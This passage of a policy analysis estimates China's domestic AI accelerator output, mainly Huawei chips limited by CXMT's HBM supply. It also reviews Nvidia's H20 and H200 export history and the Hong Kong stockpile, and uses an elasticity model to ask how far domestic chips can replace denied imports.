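where *W* is the number of HBM wafers that CXMT starts in time, *Y* is the overall yield from die to working stack, and *s* is Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM. The 0.1 is XMC's output, all of which goes to Huawei. A wafer with no defective dies or stacks would put about 1 terabyte of memory into working accelerators, after a fifth of packages fail, and the 960 has 3.5 H100e per terabyte.

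The table uses three cases for the wafers. In the first, CXMT is a year behind the schedule that Wang and colleagues expect, and in the second it is on schedule. In the third, it reaches the commentators' 150,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and stays there. The 24.5% yield is Wang and colleagues' assumption for CXMT's HBM3, and the 70% yield is roughly SK Hynix's level.

| HBM wafers for 2028 | Yield | Huawei gets 50% | Huawei gets 65% | Huawei gets 80% |
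|---|---|---|---|---|
| 385,000 (a year late) | 24.5% | 200,000 | 250,000 | 300,000 |
| | 50% | 400,000 | 510,000 | 610,000 |
| | 70% | 570,000 | 710,000 | 850,000 |
| 726,000 (on schedule) | 24.5% | 370,000 | 470,000 | 560,000 |
| | 50% | 760,000 | 950,000 | 1.1 million |
| | 70% | 1.1 million | 1.3 million | 1.6 million |
| 1.68 million (commentators' claim) | 24.5% | 860,000 | 1.1 million | 1.3 million |
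| | 50% | 1.8 million | 2.2 million | 2.6 million |
| | 70% | 2.5 million | 3.1 million | 3.7 million |

All results are in H100e, and since a 960 is about one H100e, they are also approximate numbers of chips.

The middle cell, 950,000, matches Epoch AI's forecast. To reach it, CXMT has to stay on schedule and roughly double its yield, which was still 20% to 30% in October 2026. It has little time, because the wafers for 2028 accelerators start between August 2027 and July 2028. The most plausible results range from 250,000, if CXMT is late and its yield doesn't improve, to 950,000.

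Making 750,000 chips with slower memory would add 380,000 H100e to Huawei's output if they are 950PRs, or about 760,000 if they are 960PRs. This brings Huawei's total without smuggling to roughly 600,000 to 1.7 million H100e.

Huawei's share of the HBM matters much less for China's total output, because other designers use what Huawei doesn't get. With CXMT on schedule and a yield of 50%, Chinese HBM would support about 1.4 million H100e from all designers, if their chips have as much computing power per gigabyte as the 960.

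SMIC should be able to supply the logic dies in most of these cases. If a 960 needs four dies, each the size of the 950's, the output in the middle cell would require about 8,000 wafers a month at a die yield of 35%. The highest would require about 31,000, which would be difficult if the lower estimates of SMIC's capacity are right.

A different chip could change the results as much as a better yield could. The 970 would give Huawei twice the computing power from the same memory, but Huawei doesn't plan to release it until the last quarter of 2028.

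## Can domestic chips replace the imports that are denied?

For every 100 Nvidia accelerators that don't reach China, Chinese companies can probably make the equivalent of 12 to 41 more within one to two years. That range combines the earlier estimates of supply elasticity, 0.2 to 1, with a simple model of the market. Nvidia's better chips are missing because Washington restricted what Nvidia could sell and, when it relaxed those limits, Beijing restricted what Chinese companies could buy.

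### Nvidia's sales since 2025

Until April 2025, Nvidia's main accelerator for China was the H20, which it had slowed down to comply with US rules. The US government then required a licence to export it, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the next quarter, when Nvidia sold none in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Washington granted some licences in August 2025, but sales under them came to only about $60 million.

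Nvidia's total revenue from Chinese customers fell much less. Its annual report, in *Segment Information*, gives $12.3 billion for the year to January 2024, $25.0 billion for the next year and $19.7 billion for the year to January 2026. These figures cover every product and sort customers by where they are headquartered, so they include gaming cards as well as chips that Chinese companies bought for data centres abroad.

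On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced it would allow sales of the H200. IFP, a US think tank, describes this chip as essentially an H100 with more memory, so one H200 counts as one H100e. It has more than six times the processing power of an H20. In January, the administration began reviewing export applications case by case. According to IFP, exporters had to certify that their sales would not reduce supply for American customers. The chips passed through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff. By May, the administration had approved sales to ten Chinese companies.

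In mid-July a US Commerce Department official said that H200 deliveries to China had begun in very limited numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026), which put them at less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, and stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, interim chief executive at the time, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

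By then Beijing was holding back most of the supply. Reuters' sources, cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, awaiting approval to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The Information had reported in July that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, and wanted companies to prefer Chinese chips for inference (running finished models).

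The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $25,000 each, that many H200s would cost $15 billion. Nvidia's H200 sales to China were below $1 billion in the quarter to July, out of total revenue of $96.2 billion. Together with the $2.4 billion that followed, those sales would cover at most about 136,000 chips. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the stock in Hong Kong, or the sources may have overstated its size. Licensed deliveries to the mainland were probably between 50,000 and 130,000.

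Nvidia also kept selling less powerful products in China. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped there in the first half of 2026, and hardly any of these can have been H200s. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have since ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules and have a combined list price of over $35 billion.

### How much computing power is missing?

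The answer depends on which chips China would otherwise have imported. The table compares three cases with China's estimated output of 1.1 million H100e in 2026. The H20 row assumes that Nvidia would have kept selling $4 billion of H20s a quarter at $12,000 each.

| Missing imports | H100e | Share of China's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| One year of H20 sales | 200,000 | 18% |
| The H200s in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 55% |
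| 3 million H200s | 3 million | 270% |

The 3 million figure is McGuire's scenario for H200 exports in 2026. He calculated that it would exceed what China could make in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. The earlier estimate for 2028, about 1.4 million H100e from all designers with Chinese HBM, supports his calculation. IFP estimated that the H200 volume under discussion in 2026 was about four times China's output. If China makes 1.1 million H100e, four times its output would be over 4 million H200s, so IFP probably assumed lower Chinese output.

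The loss of the H20 is greater than its peak speed suggests. The chip has only 15% of an H100's peak speed but reads its memory faster, at 4 TB/s. A year's sales, about 1.3 million chips, would have as much memory bandwidth as 1.6 million H100s, more than twice the total for all the accelerators Huawei made in 2025.

The H200s would also bring in high-bandwidth memory, the part that China lacks most. Each has 141 GB of HBM3E, which the United States bans from sale to China as a separate part but allows inside a finished H200. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong contain about 85 million gigabytes. That is 2.6 times what CXMT could supply for 2026 accelerators if it kept to Epoch AI's schedule, which it probably hasn't.

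The next table gives the number of Huawei chips that would match those 600,000 H200s.

| Huawei chip | To match computing power | To match memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 910C | 790,000 | 900,000 |
| 950DT | 1.2 million | 720,000 |
| 950PR | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

Huawei will probably ship 1.2 to 1.5 million accelerators of all kinds in 2026, so matching the chips in that one stockpile would take most of a year's output.

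These comparisons are only on paper, and in August Liang of DIGITIMES reported that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200. Prices support this. AsiaOne reported that by late October mainland sellers were asking over 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, roughly triple the price a year earlier. That is 750,000 yuan per card, including its share of the rest of the server, compared with about 250,000 yuan for a 950DT. Per unit of peak computing power, the H200 cost roughly 50% more. Its software and its strength in training probably explain much of the difference.

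Chinese companies have other ways to fill the gap:

- **Smuggled chips.** Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, about a third of all China's AI computing power. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.
- **Rented computing power.** ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October that Chinese companies would have access to about 1 million H100e in foreign clouds in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The US rule of November 2026 restricts large rentals, so the second figure now looks too high.
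- **Graphics cards.** If an RTX Pro 5500 has a ninth of an H200's processing power, which is McGuire's figure for the maximum that US rules normally allow, 3 million of them would have 330,000 H100e. The rules are looser for cards not designed for data centres, so the total could be higher.

Even with imports, China has a small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share at about 10% of the computing power added since 2022, including Chinese chips, compared with 72% for the United States.

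### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good place to see how much computing power domestic chips provide when Huawei concentrates them. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the site's computing power from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building, then used the amount of heat those units could remove to estimate how much electrical power the computers could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI servers, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured streaks from moving fans suggested which ones were running.

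Three were in operation by August. Cottier and Bye estimate that they contain about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). The images don't show which chips are inside, so the estimate also relies on Huawei's sales and an assumed four-month delay between sale and use.

Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, and it contains about 11% of the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March. Yet it has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. That puts Colossus 2 at about 1.1 million H100e, as much as all the accelerators Chinese companies will make in 2026. The H200s stored in Hong Kong would provide seven times as much computing power as Horinger.

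The site will grow slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the fourth building will bring it to 104,000 H100e in December 2026, and that a fifth, with Ascend 950 chips, will bring it to 141,000 in early 2028. The fifth building adds 37,000 H100e, which is less than the combined compute four Chinese companies got from deliveries of 10,000 H200s each. The slow growth is due to construction time as well as chip supply, since each building takes about two years to build and fit out.

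### Does keeping Nvidia out help Huawei?

Nvidia argues that a ban gives Huawei a captive market and the money to improve its chips. In April 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). HotHardware's *NVIDIA Reports Record Earnings As AI Data Center Revenue Soars* reports that Kress has warned that Chinese competitors are "making progress" and could disrupt the structure of the global industry over the long term. She also repeated Huang's view that American companies need to compete for developers in China.

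McGuire answers that Huawei can't meet existing demand. If it sells every chip it can make, an imported H200 doesn't take a sale from it and only adds to China's computing power. Events since he wrote have mostly supported this. The 910C sold out and prices rose. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September Huawei also put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it couldn't satisfy buyers at home.

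The end of H20 sales in 2025 also gives little support to Nvidia's claim in the short run. Huawei's shipments grew strongly that year, but it made the extra chips largely with foreign memory it had bought before Washington restricted the H20, and having more customers would not have given it more memory.

Nvidia can reply that the damage comes later, because high prices and guaranteed customers fund Chinese companies' research and factories and help them gain experience. These companies have plenty of money. SMIC's quarterly revenue reached a record $3 billion in 2026. Two chip designers listed in Shanghai in December 2025, with Moore Threads raising about 8 billion yuan and MetaX about 4 billion, and their sales have since grown several-fold. Investors would probably have paid less for these two companies if Nvidia had been free to sell its best chips in China.

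But it is much less clear that this money relieves the shortage. SMIC earns much of its revenue from older kinds of chips, so its record is weak evidence about accelerators. The designers can spend their money on better chips and software, but also on outbidding each other for the same wafers and memory. CXMT, which matters most for HBM, already makes large profits from ordinary DRAM, so a lack of cash isn't limiting its HBM production.

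A better argument for Nvidia is that companies gain experience, particularly in software, by using domestic chips. A company that has rewritten its programs for Ascend chips has less reason to go back to Nvidia, and its engineers find faults that Huawei can fix. Both effects can last long after a shortage ends.

Beijing's behaviour complicates both positions. In a paper on an earlier proposal to sell China the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip, IFP argued that China would create artificial demand for domestic chips whatever Washington allowed. Beijing has since done roughly that by limiting H200 purchases and steering inference towards Chinese chips. Chinese policy therefore reserves part of the market for Huawei, and US permission to export can't open that part.

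McGuire called China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get more powerful chips. That explanation is less convincing now that Washington has approved a chip six times as powerful and Beijing has still kept most of those chips out. China might be waiting for Blackwell chips. More likely, some officials believe that imports would weaken domestic suppliers, as Nvidia says, or fear that Washington could cut off imports again.

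### What share of imports displaces domestic chips?

Economics can turn this disagreement into a question about elasticity. Suppose that one extra batch of imported accelerators arrives. The price falls a little, buyers take more chips and domestic companies make fewer. The share of the batch that crowds out domestic output is

displaced share = *E* × *d* ÷ (*E* × *d* + *D*)

where *E* is the elasticity of domestic supply, *d* is the domestic share of the market and *D* is the size of the demand elasticity, meaning the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

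For example, suppose that 700,000 of the 1 million chips in a market are domestic, so *d* is 0.7, and that buyers spend the same total amount whatever the price, so *D* is 1. If *E* is 0.2, 10,000 extra imports lower the price by about 0.88%. Buyers take 8,800 more chips and domestic companies make 1,200 fewer, so 12% of the extra imports displace domestic chips. If *E* is 2, the price falls by only 0.42%, but domestic companies respond more strongly and make 5,800 fewer chips, so 58% of the extra imports displace domestic ones.

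The formula also works when imports fall. If 10,000 imports are lost, domestic companies replace 1,200 of them in the first case and 5,800 in the second. The table applies this to the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong.

| Supply elasticity | Share replaced | H100e replaced | H100e still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 600,000 |
| 0.2 | 12% | 70,000 | 530,000 |
| 1 | 41% | 250,000 | 350,000 |
| 2 | 58% | 350,000 | 250,000 |

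The first row corresponds to McGuire's claim that imports only add to the total. This claim is nearly true for the first six months, when the elasticity of supply is near zero. The second and third rows cover the range for one to two years. The results are rough because the formula is meant for small changes, and 600,000 H100e is more than half of China's annual output.

The displaced share also depends on the demand elasticity, which nobody has measured. With *E* at 0.2, the displaced share rises to 22% if *D* is 0.5 and falls to 7% if *D* is 2. The domestic share makes less difference. Chinese designers shipped about 62% of units in the first half of 2026, and using 0.6 instead of 0.7 lowers the displaced share from 12% to 11%.

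The formula assumes that imported and domestic chips are interchangeable, but the price gap between the H200 and the 950DT suggests that they are not. A company that can't get H200s to train a model may not buy Ascends instead. Beijing's policy separates the two markets further by reserving H200s for training and favouring Chinese chips for inference. If only half of the H200s compete with domestic chips, the displaced share falls from 12% to about 6%. Imports could even help Huawei, because companies that train better models need more chips to run them.

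The model also assumes that the price balances supply and demand. When a chip is sold out at its listed price, extra imports first shorten the queue, and Huawei loses no sales until the queue is gone.

### Why the long-run answer can differ

Over three years or more, the elasticity of supply could exceed 1 if Chinese factories can get chipmaking tools. Imports would then displace more domestic chips, and a ban would lead Chinese companies to make more of their own. Nvidia's argument gets stronger with time, but tighter controls on chipmaking tools would weaken it.

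The formula also leaves out learning, which can make a temporary loss of sales permanent. If 600,000 H200s displaced 70,000 H100e of domestic chips, Chinese companies would lose about 7% of a year's output. At a steady pace of production, that would put them three to four weeks behind in manufacturing experience. With an elasticity of 2, they would be nearly four months behind, and repeated imports would add to the delay each year.

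Expectations about future imports could matter more than the lost production. CXMT and SMIC have to order tools up to two years before they arrive, so they have to predict whether customers will still want Chinese chips in 2029. If they expect Washington to allow H200s or better chips, they may order fewer tools before any imports arrive. Beijing can largely prevent this by promising to limit imports or requiring data centres to buy a minimum share of Chinese chips. If suppliers trust that promise, allowing some H200s in for training would do little to discourage their investment.
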